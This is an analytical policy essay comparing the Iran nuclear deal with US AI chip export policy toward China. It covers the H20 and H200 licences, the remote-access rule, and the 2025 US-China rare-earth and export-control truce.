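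The uranium is now the main obstacle. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA last estimated Iran's stockpile of 60% enriched uranium at 440.9 kg, as of the day the bombing began in June 2025, and cannot establish how much there is now or where it is. If enriched further, 440.9 kg would be enough for about ten bombs. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors do not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the attack. Iran's security chief has ruled out sending the uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. On 7 December the head of Iran's atomic agency, Mohammad Eslami, said that there were no IAEA inspectors in the country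 and that the supreme leader had not authorised nuclear talks with the United States.

### Why the deal failed

Supporters of the deal point out that it worked as intended while both sides carried it out. Iran cut its enriched uranium stockpile by more than 95%, stayed below the main limits for over three years and let inspectors verify this. It kept to the limits for a year after the United States left, which is hard to explain if it had been waiting for a chance to abandon the deal.

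Critics reply that the limits only postponed the problem. After eight years, Iran could start making up to 200 centrifuges a year of each of two advanced types, at first without rotors. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that this would give Iran a "surge capacity" once the first limits expired. The cap on centrifuges at Natanz would have ended in January 2026, and breakout time would have begun to shrink even if everyone had complied. Iran's engineers also kept learning, because the deal let them test advanced centrifuges on a small scale throughout.

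The critics are right about the expiry dates, but the limits were not all set to end at the same time. The caps on the stockpile and enrichment level were to last until 2031, and some monitoring until 2041. Iran also gained much of the knowledge that now worries American officials after the United States withdrew, by running advanced centrifuges in large numbers. State Department officials have estimated that, because of what Iran learned in those years, breakout time would stay below a year even if it went back to the original limits.

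The American withdrawal therefore best explains why the deal collapsed when it did. It is much less clear whether the deal would have lasted until 2031 without the withdrawal. Iran was already complaining before 2018 that foreign banks were staying away, and the parties had not agreed on what would replace the limits.

But the deal's design was also partly to blame for the withdrawal. Obama had not submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, because he would almost certainly have lost the vote. In March 2015, four months before negotiators reached the deal, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". In 1974 Congress had kept Nixon and Ford from delivering the trade relief they had promised Moscow. Obama was able to deliver the relief he had promised Iran, but he could not commit his successor to maintaining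 it.

### What each side could take back

The United States restored its sanctions within six months of withdrawing from the deal, using orders that took almost no effort to issue. Iran had shipped its uranium abroad and had to enrich more. It exceeded the deal's stockpile cap 14 months after the American withdrawal and took nearly three years to reach 60% enrichment. Some of the delay was deliberate. Iran hoped that gradual breaches would persuade the other governments to restore its trade, and it could have reinstalled its stored centrifuges faster. Even so, a government can reimpose a suspended sanction within a week, which is faster than it can replace a physical stockpile it has shipped abroad.

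Iran also gained the benefits of sanctions relief more slowly than it lost them. Banks and manufacturers were slow to return after January 2016 because they feared the sanctions would come back, and many left before the 2018 deadlines. So a president's power to reinstate sanctions reduced the value of the relief even while the deal was in force.

The advantage lasted only until Iran rebuilt its programme, which no American order could remove. Iran then held more enriched uranium than before the deal, at a much higher level of enrichment. The United States and Israel used force, which wrecked the plants but left inspectors unable to find the uranium.

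### How much applies to near-peers

The parties wrote that the deal should not set a precedent for any other state. That was a legal precaution, but there are also practical reasons to be cautious about using the deal as a model for the United States and China.

Iran accepted nearly all of the deal's limits, and the United States accepted none on its own nuclear weapons. Iran agreed partly because American sanctions could cut it off from most of the world's banks and because it had to take the threat of bombing seriously. The United States could not put China under comparable pressure without unacceptable harm to itself, and China would expect matching limits on the United States. The deal's snapback provision for restoring UN sanctions would not work either, since the United States and China can each veto any Security Council resolution that would impose sanctions on them in the first place.

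The sanctions relief also differed in kind from an easing of chip controls. Iran got oil revenue, banking services and aircraft, while a separate channel screened its purchases of nuclear equipment. The relief may have freed funds for other purposes, but it did not directly increase Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. Chips would directly increase the AI capability that a deal was supposed to limit, so easing controls on them in return for restraint would be more like giving Iran centrifuges in return for limits on enrichment.

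The deal's mechanics are easier to copy. Negotiators could have relief begin on the day inspectors confirm that one side has completed its steps, and lapse unless both governments renew it. They could also set a ceiling based on how much warning each side needs if the other breaks out, although there is no agreed AI equivalent of 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium.

A deal between near-peers like the United States and China might be harder to reach than the Iran deal, but also harder to abandon. When the United States withdrew from the Iran deal in 2018, Iran could do very little to hurt it in return, and the Europeans could not make up Iran's losses. China could respond to a broken promise within days by restricting exports that American companies need.

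## American AI chip sales to China: the H20 and the H200

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. President Trump relaxed the restrictions twice in 2025, in July for Nvidia's H20 chip and in December for the much more powerful H200. Both times he asked for a share of the sales revenue. China did not agree to limit its AI in return, and the Chinese government then kept its companies from buying most of the chips on offer.

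### From a fixed lead to the largest possible lead

For years American officials aimed to keep China a couple of generations behind in chips, and let American companies sell it somewhat better ones as Chinese products improved. On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that this "sliding scale" no longer suited the times and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. *Back to the Future*, a study of the H20 decision by the research firm Rhodium Group, calls the new policy "freeze-in-place", because the best chip that China could buy would stay the same while the rest of the industry advanced.

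Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the new rules. They applied to civilian buyers as well as the Chinese army. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives the army access to the best commercial AI, so controls could not effectively target the military alone. BIS also restricted the machinery and software that China would need to make such chips itself.

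A chip needed a licence if it crossed both of two thresholds. The first was a processing performance score of 4,800. BIS calculated the score by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's A100 does 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 4,992. The second threshold was a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips.

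The rules covered only chips that crossed both thresholds, so Nvidia slowed the connections to 400 gigabytes a second, left processing performance unchanged and sold the resulting chips to China as the A800 and H800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults BIS for relying too much on connection speed and underestimating what a buyer could do with large numbers of weaker chips. Access Partnership's *Access Alert* reports that BIS dropped the connection-speed test in October 2023 and added limits on processing performance per square millimetre of silicon. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits.

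| Chip | Processing performance | Connection speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Legal until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 | By licence from January 2026 |

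For a chip of the H20's size, the controls began at a processing performance of 2,400. The H20 has only 15% of the H200's processing performance, so it is poor at training large models, but its memory is almost as fast as the H200's. This makes it very good at inference, which is the use of a finished model. The chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it writes an answer, so memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. BIS had limited processing performance but not memory speed, much as SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit the number of warheads.

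The Biden administration kept tightening the controls until it left office. In December 2024 it restricted the fast memory that AI chips use and, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, added 140 companies and other organisations to its trade blacklist. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

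### The H20 ban and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 BIS sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence to sell the H20, or any chip of similar performance, to China. Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125% the same day. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it could no longer use. BIS did not publish a rule after sending the letter, so it could lift the requirement without any formal procedure.

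Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later the company said the government had assured it that licences would be granted.

American officials contradicted one another about what the United States had received for reversing the H20 ban. In June, after trade talks with China in London, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Senate that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". In July Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the H20 was a concession in return for Chinese rare-earth magnets. Other officials said the ban had been a bargaining chip from the start, though according to Rhodium Group nobody in the administration had said so before. China's commerce ministry described the reversal as America's own initiative and acknowledged no exchange.

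The administration seems more likely to have started calling the ban a bargaining chip after imposing it than to have planned to trade it. A bargaining chip works only if the other side knows what it must do to have it removed, as Moscow did with the missiles that NATO planned to deploy after 1979. In April, nobody had told Beijing what would end the H20 ban. By July, Chinese restrictions on rare earths were hurting American manufacturers, and the ban was one of the few things Washington could give up quickly. Even by Lutnick's account, each side only eased a restriction on the other, and neither accepted a limit on its own AI.

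Besides magnets, Lutnick gave another reason for the sales, which was to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack", meaning American chips and the software that runs on them. If selling the H20 would create that dependence, Washington had a reason to allow the sales even if China gave nothing in return, and Beijing had a reason to refuse the chips.

In August Trump announced that Nvidia and its American competitor AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. He said he had first asked for 20%. Trade lawyers doubted the payment was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law bars the government from charging for export licences. By the end of the month, the government had not published a rule for collecting the money.

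Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the three months to late October, so the American government's share would have been at most $7.5 million.

### The H200 licences

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. He wrote that Xi Jinping had "responded positively" and that the United States would receive 25%. The H200 has almost seven times the H20's processing performance. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

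BIS published the terms in January 2026. It would now consider each licence application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. The new policy covered chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second, which included the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. The Blackwell B200, at about 36,000, was well above the performance limit. Exporters had to get the chips tested by an independent laboratory in the United States and show that the sales would not cause shortages for American customers. They could ship to China at most half the volume of a product that they had sold in the United States.

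The testing requirement also gave the government a way to collect its 25%. TSMC makes the H200 for Nvidia in Taiwan. As AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains, the chips have to enter the United States before going on to China, and the government charges a tariff when they arrive. A tariff on imports avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

Nvidia and AMD applied to sell 3.4 million chips. By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published these figures in November in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). His committee calls the release the most detailed disclosure ever made under the export control law. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) lists some of the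 approved quantities: 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon says all four companies have ties to the Chinese military.

Very few of these chips had reached China by July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that shipments so far were "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing was holding them back because it wanted Chinese companies to use the H200 only where Chinese chips could not yet replace it, mostly for training. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites press reports that Chinese officials told companies in July they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and should favour Chinese processors for inference.

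Beijing later allowed some chips in. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries, but that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. Anonymous sources told Reuters that by November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong.

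That last figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At about $27,000 a chip, the price in news reports before sales began, that would pay for roughly 90,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost more than $16 billion. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stockpile as sales, or the sources overestimated it.

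On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether sales would resume.

Three days later Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His explanation is right about the Chinese government but misleading about Chinese companies, which wanted the chips. By the end of October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year before. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia processor, the RTX Pro 5500, which American rules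 allow.

### How much the sales could change the pace

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. China's total included 2.69 million chips of types that American companies had designed for the Chinese market. About 790,000 of these were A800s and H800s, and the other 1.9 million were H20s and a planned successor. If China had got none of the H20-class chips and found no replacement, the ratio would have been 5.3 to one. Without the A800s and H800s as well, it would have been 7.5 to one.

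These counts are rough. CSIS left out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and it assumed that planned deliveries would go ahead, though Washington and then Beijing interrupted those of the H20. It also counted all chips equally, regardless of their power. The 1.9 million H20s are equal to about 285,000 H200s in processing performance but nearly 1.6 million in memory speed, so the H20 sales helped China much more with running AI models than with training them. If China had taken all 880,000 licensed H200s, they would have added about three times as much raw processing power as the H20s.

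In December 2025, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposed the H200 decision, estimated how much new AI computing power the United States and China would each get from chips made in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, it estimated that the United States would get between 21 and 49 times as much as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that to between about one and seven times. The ranges are wide because they depend on how many chips China would buy and on how much numerical precision the calculations need, since only newer chips run faster at very low precision. Actual sales were far below the unrestricted level, so the estimate greatly overstates the policy's actual effect.

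Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power and model performance, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the processing power of the AI supercomputers it could identify and China had about 15%, though its data covered only a small part of the world's total. In January 2026 it estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months.

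The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Chinese developers are good at getting more out of less hardware, and they have also used American chips that they bought before the rules tightened, smuggled in or rented abroad. DeepSeek, for instance, trained the models that startled American investors in January 2025 on Nvidia chips that American companies could no longer legally sell to China.

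An average gap in months can also hide large differences between skills. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports tests that British and American government institutes ran in July on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers gave it 41 known flaws in widely used browser software. It never exploited one to run its own code, while the best American models did so about 20 times. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the tests compared the models' abilities, not what the public could do with them.

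One can roughly estimate how much time the H200s would save China. Suppose that the computing power behind the leading models grows fourfold every year, close to the past trend, so that doubling one's computing power saves six months. Suppose also that China's existing AI chips have the computing power of 1.5 million H200s, a guess that fits the CSIS counts. The 880,000 licensed chips would then add 59% to China's computing power and save it about four months. The 200,000 that Beijing was reportedly willing to admit would save about five weeks.

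This treats all of China's chips as one pool. CSIS argues that the national total matters less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to keep up. It thought China could already match the largest American training cluster of the time, which had about 100,000 chips. By that reasoning, 200,000 H200s reserved for training could matter a good deal if Beijing gave most of them to one or two companies. But CSIS also expects a leading model to need millions of chips by 2030, and a country that depends on small batches of imports will find it much harder to gather that many.

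### Dependence, self-sufficiency and time

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that American restrictions help Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, grow by protecting its home market. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) describes both positions. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia would earn billions from the sales and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use the chips.

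The case for selling rests partly on software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Huawei's alternative is less reliable, and switching to it takes time. If Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's chips, they have less reason to switch, and Huawei gets fewer customers to pay for its research and find faults in its products. This argument was stronger before 2022. Since then Chinese companies have seen Washington ban the A100, the H800 and the H20, and any sensible manager buying the H200 would also prepare for another ban. Rhodium Group says Huawei is working on software to let programs written for CUDA run on its own chips. Huawei used the same method to replace Android on its phones after American sanctions.

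The evidence suggests that Huawei already sells every AI chip it can make, so Nvidia's sales probably add to China's total supply rather than displace Huawei's chips. In mid-2025 American officials estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Other estimates reached 700,000 or more, largely because Huawei had used front companies to obtain parts from TSMC. Nvidia had by then shipped more than 3.6 million Blackwells in a little over half a year. The tripling of H200 prices in 2026 also suggests a shortage. Huawei therefore probably gains little from keeping Nvidia out, at least until its factories can produce more.

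Those factories depend on foreign machinery, so restricting chipmaking equipment limits how many chips China can make, whereas banning chip sales increases demand for Chinese replacements. The most coherent version of the Trump administration's policy is to sell chips and keep the equipment controls, and Rhodium expected the administration to choose it. The drawback is that equipment controls help Chinese toolmakers find customers at home, but those toolmakers need many years to catch up.

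American export controls very probably sped up China's efforts to become self-sufficient in chips. Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began in October 2022, but the controls gave private companies, which had preferred American products, their own reason to support the effort. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese company SMIC, though the American rules aimed to hold Chinese factories at 14 to 16 nanometres. Even so, three years after the controls began, China still made far fewer AI chips than it wanted, and its best ones were worse than the H200.

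Those who think sales narrow the American lead can cite the numbers in the licences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* notes that H200 sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, which helps it develop better models. It adds that the licence conditions will be hard to enforce. BIS cannot easily check what a Chinese company does with a chip inside its own data centre, and the cap based on American sales would do little to limit military use.

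Denying China AI chips does gain the United States time, but a few months are valuable only if it uses them, for example to strengthen its defences against AI-assisted attacks or to negotiate limits while it is still ahead. Companies in both countries spent 2025 and 2026 building as fast as they could. In such a race, denial slows Chinese companies but gives American ones no reason to slow down.

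### When the receiver limits its own purchases

The Chinese government allowed too few H200 imports for either side's prediction about the sales to come true. Supporters had expected Chinese companies to become dependent on American technology, while opponents had expected China to acquire large numbers of powerful chips.

Rhodium Group had warned in July 2025 that Beijing might not leave the choice to its companies. Chinese regulators can restrict foreign technology on cybersecurity grounds, and in 2024 they issued energy-efficiency rules that on paper already ruled out new H20 installations. China's leaders also believe in principle that the country's security and economy should not depend on its main rival, a view that Lutnick's remark about addiction must have reinforced.

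The Chinese government and Chinese companies value the chips differently. A company like ByteDance needs computing power this year and would lose customers without it. The government would suffer the consequences if Washington cut off the supply in a crisis, and it wants Huawei to have buyers. It can admit some H200s for training and steer inference towards Chinese chips, which uses the imports where they help most and still protects the market for domestic chips. If it keeps this up, China gets much of the benefit of looser American restrictions while depending little on American chips.

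The H200 gives Washington little to bargain with, because China limits its own purchases of the chip and is unlikely to concede much for permission to buy more. By contrast, Chinese launch companies in the 1990s needed American satellites, and Iran wanted to sell its oil. China might offer more for machinery that helps it make its own chips, but Washington has the strongest reasons to withhold that machinery.

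Rhodium identifies another problem with a sliding scale. If Washington allows the sale of better chips whenever Huawei improves, China benefits twice from every Huawei advance, first from the advance itself and then from the looser American controls that follow. A sliding scale would therefore reward China for increasing its capability, whereas the Iran deal rewarded Iran for reducing its own.

Beijing may still have valued the chips. Officials may have held back imports partly to make Washington think that its concession was small and that it should offer Blackwells next. They may also have been waiting to see how long the new policy would last. That caution was reasonable, since Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026, less than a year after Trump approved the sales and while American licences were still in force. The chips' unofficial market price was rising, and it is probably the best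 evidence of what they were worth to those who wanted to use them.

### Tightening again in 2026

Even while it was approving H200 licences, the administration restricted other forms of American AI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals in the United States. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, officials seem to have feared what such models could do in a cyberattack. A preview of one had autonomously found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

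Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched off the models for everyone. Businesses and government agencies in allied countries lost access without warning. The export control thus temporarily kept Americans from using a powerful American model too. This was hardly self-limitation in the arms-control sense, because Washington had not intended that effect, did not commit to maintaining it and did not ask any rival to do the same, and Anthropic could continue its own research. The episode did show that the government can restrict access to a model within days, far faster than it can slow a rival by withholding chips.

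Denying a model to foreigners does not restrict comparable models made abroad. Moonshot planned to publish the full weights of Kimi K3, the numbers that make up the trained model, about six weeks after the directive. Once a model's weights are published, anyone with enough hardware can download and run it, and no government can withdraw it. Kimi K3 was weaker than the best American models in the cyber tests, so the directive may have protected a real American lead, though that lead will not last.

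The other gap in the controls was remote access. American rules restricted shipping chips to China, but a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. The Institute for Security and Technology calls this a path of least resistance for buyers trying to avoid the controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS clear authority over such rentals, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but the Senate had not acted on it by mid-November.

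Then a scandal forced the administration to act. Huang resigned from Nvidia in early November over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. American investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Bessent publicly accused the Commerce Department of acting too slowly. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing. If Trump was right, the administration had been easing enforcement to protect the truce with China, giving China unannounced relief without anyone being able to say what the United States got in return.

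The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency's announcement, says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is an unusual thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale" to China.

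Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the rule restricts chip exports rather than renting itself. An exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS sets the limit for "significant" at a total processing performance of 12 million, equal to about 760 H200s or 330 Blackwell B200s. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough to run a modest service, but far too little to train a leading model. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over linked data centres.

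The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but it makes an exception for American companies. It formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights.

Chinese developers could easily lose more from the end of chip rentals than they gained from the H200. Rentals gave them access to Blackwells, which they could not legally import, and Beijing had less reason to object to chips that stayed abroad than to American hardware in Chinese data centres. There is no reliable public estimate of how much computing power they were renting, so it is hard to say how much the rule will slow them. Some will turn to smuggling. Huang, who was soon back in his job, told senators on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips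 in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

The United States can also take back rented computing power, unlike a delivered chip. When a Chinese company rents an H200 in Malaysia, the operator can end its access the same day, and the company keeps only the models it has already trained. A government that wanted to offer relief it could later withdraw would do better to license rentals than to allow chip sales. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and BIS has not said how many licences it will grant.

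## The US–China truce on rare earths and export controls

In April 2025 China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths, and within weeks American carmakers ran short of magnets. The United States retaliated by restricting exports of chip-design software, ethane and jet engines. The two governments went through two rounds of restrictions and retaliation in 2025 and ended each by easing restrictions together. In the truce that Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, each side eased measures against the other in return for the same. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027.

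### Why rare earths give China leverage

Rare earths are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another. Most countries left the business because Chinese plants separated them more cheaply. China now refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets. It has almost all the capacity to refine the heavier rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, which keep a magnet working in a hot motor.

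A car or a missile needs only a small, cheap quantity of rare earths. But a manufacturer that cannot get a rare-earth magnet may lose the sale of a whole car, which is far more than the Chinese supplier loses by not selling the magnet. New mines and refineries take years to build, and Chinese producers can undercut them when they open.

China modelled its export controls on American ones. Kate Koren, Scott Kennedy, Philip Luck and Ilaria Mazzocco, in CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* (2026), trace the system to a 2020 law that borrowed heavily from the United States. China's control codes also follow the American format, with samarium metal listed under 1C902. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use.

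China imposed the rare-earth controls on 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs. *Announcement No. 18* (2025) of China's Ministry of Commerce required licences to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, and some magnets that contain them. The rule applied to exports to every country. A ministry spokesperson told CGTN (2025) that such controls were common international practice and that China was willing to discuss export controls with other governments.

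### From Geneva to London

On 12 May, in Geneva, the two governments removed the largest of their April tariff increases, suspended another 24 percentage points for 90 days and kept 10%. In the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), China promised to "suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken against the United States since 2 April. The negotiators did not specify which measures, as the law firm White & Case pointed out. American officials expected rare earth exports to resume, but China could argue that its licensing rule applied to all countries and so was not a countermeasure against the United States.

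The next day the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export law. According to Koren and colleagues, China then stopped exporting the controlled rare earths entirely. That month, Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it lacked magnets.

BIS retaliated with letters to individual companies, the method it had used for the H20 in April. Some of the letters restricted sales of electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to lay out and test chips. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, dominate the market. Another letter required Enterprise Products, a Texas pipeline company, to get a licence to sell ethane to China, because BIS said the gas, used mainly to make plastics, might have a military use. The government also suspended existing licences for aircraft engines and machine tools.

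The ethane restriction immediately hurt American sellers. China was buying about half of American ethane exports, and companies could not easily send the cargoes elsewhere (Fortune, 2025). By early June, exports had fallen to their lowest level in nearly five years (Strahan, 2025, *US ethane exports slump as China flows blocked*). Later that month, Washington let tankers sail to Chinese ports but not unload. *US Allows Ethane Cargoes to Sail to China But Not Discharge* (Bloomberg, 2025) described this as a modest easing of curbs used as leverage.

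Negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June and settled the details by the end of the month. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that once the Chinese delivered rare earths, "we'll take down our countermeasures" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The Chinese ministry told CGTN (2025) that it would review and approve applications for eligible items, and that the United States would remove restrictions "accordingly".

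On 2 July BIS withdrew its 29 May letter to Synopsys (Synopsys, 2025). Siemens had restored its Chinese customers' access by the next day, according to Hemmelgarn (2025). The United States also restored licences for ethane and jet engines that week, and reversed its policy on the H20 later in July.

The London settlement was uneven. The United States withdrew its new restrictions, while China kept its licence requirement and promised to process applications. China could later reduce supplies by processing applications more slowly. The United States would have to issue new restrictions, which China could call a breach of the deal.

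### The affiliates rule and China's answer

BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and organisations that American firms generally cannot supply without a licence. Until September 2025 the restrictions did not automatically cover a listed company's subsidiaries, so a listed Chinese firm could try to buy through a subsidiary that was not on the list.

The affiliates rule, which BIS published on 30 September, extended the restrictions to any company in which listed entities together own at least half. If one listed firm owns 30% of a company and another owns 25%, the rule covers that company. BIS modelled the rule on a test the Treasury uses for financial sanctions, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*.

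According to Koren and colleagues, Washington had at least implicitly promised in June not to issue new controls on China. The affiliates rule greatly expanded the existing controls, though American officials could present it as closing a loophole.

China responded on 9 October with several new rules. The most far-reaching, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), adapted three American techniques and applied to goods that foreign companies made outside China.

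- The United States claims authority over some foreign goods that contain enough American parts, usually 25% by value. China set its threshold at 0.1%. A Japanese company selling a $1,000 motor part to a German customer would have needed Beijing's permission if the part contained $1 of the listed Chinese rare earths.
- Under the American foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad with American technology can need an American licence. China claimed the same authority over magnets and certain other materials made abroad with its rare-earth technology.
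- China would generally refuse licences to buyers on its own blacklists and to subsidiaries in which those buyers held at least half the shares.

The ministry would also generally refuse sales to foreign military users. It would review applications case by case if the goods were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, for the equipment that makes those chips, or for AI research with potential military uses. The 14-nanometre threshold is close to the one in the American controls of 2022.

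ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could have come under both American and Chinese export controls. BIS had claimed authority over its machines until the Dutch government adopted similar controls. In October, ASML was lobbying the Dutch and American governments over the Chinese rule, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) thought China's rules went further than similar American ones because they covered many commercial goods, whether or not these had a national security use. SMM's *Ministry of Commerce* reports that China's commerce ministry replied that the range of items was limited and that it would make licensing easier.

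China issued its rules ten days after Washington announced the affiliates rule, and the timing suggests retaliation. The American rule may explain less about the content of China's rules, because Beijing had already created the legal basis for controlling foreign-made goods in regulations it issued in October 2024.

### Two accounts of the Busan deal

Trump and Xi met in Busan before most of China's new rules took effect. The White House then described the deal in its *Fact Sheet* (2025), and China's Commerce Ministry gave its own account in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the Outcomes of China-U.S. Economic and Trade Consultations*.

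| | White House | Chinese Commerce Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| China's rules of October 2025 | China suspends them worldwide | China suspends them for one year and will "study and refine specific plans" |
| China's older mineral controls | China issues general licences, a "de facto removal" of controls since 2023 | No commitment listed |
| Affiliates rule | The United States suspends it for one year | The same |
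| Shipping measures | Each side suspends or removes its own | Each side suspends its own for one year |
| Soybeans | China buys at least 25 million tonnes a year from 2026 to 2028 | "Expanding agricultural product trade" |

The American and Chinese accounts agree on the October rules and the affiliates rule. They differ most on the April licensing system, which was already hurting American manufacturers. In December 2025 China confirmed that it had granted some general licences, which let an exporter make repeated shipments to a customer without applying each time, but it did not abolish the licensing system. The White House had described a far larger concession than Beijing acknowledged, much as American officials had oversold China's missile promises in the 1990s.

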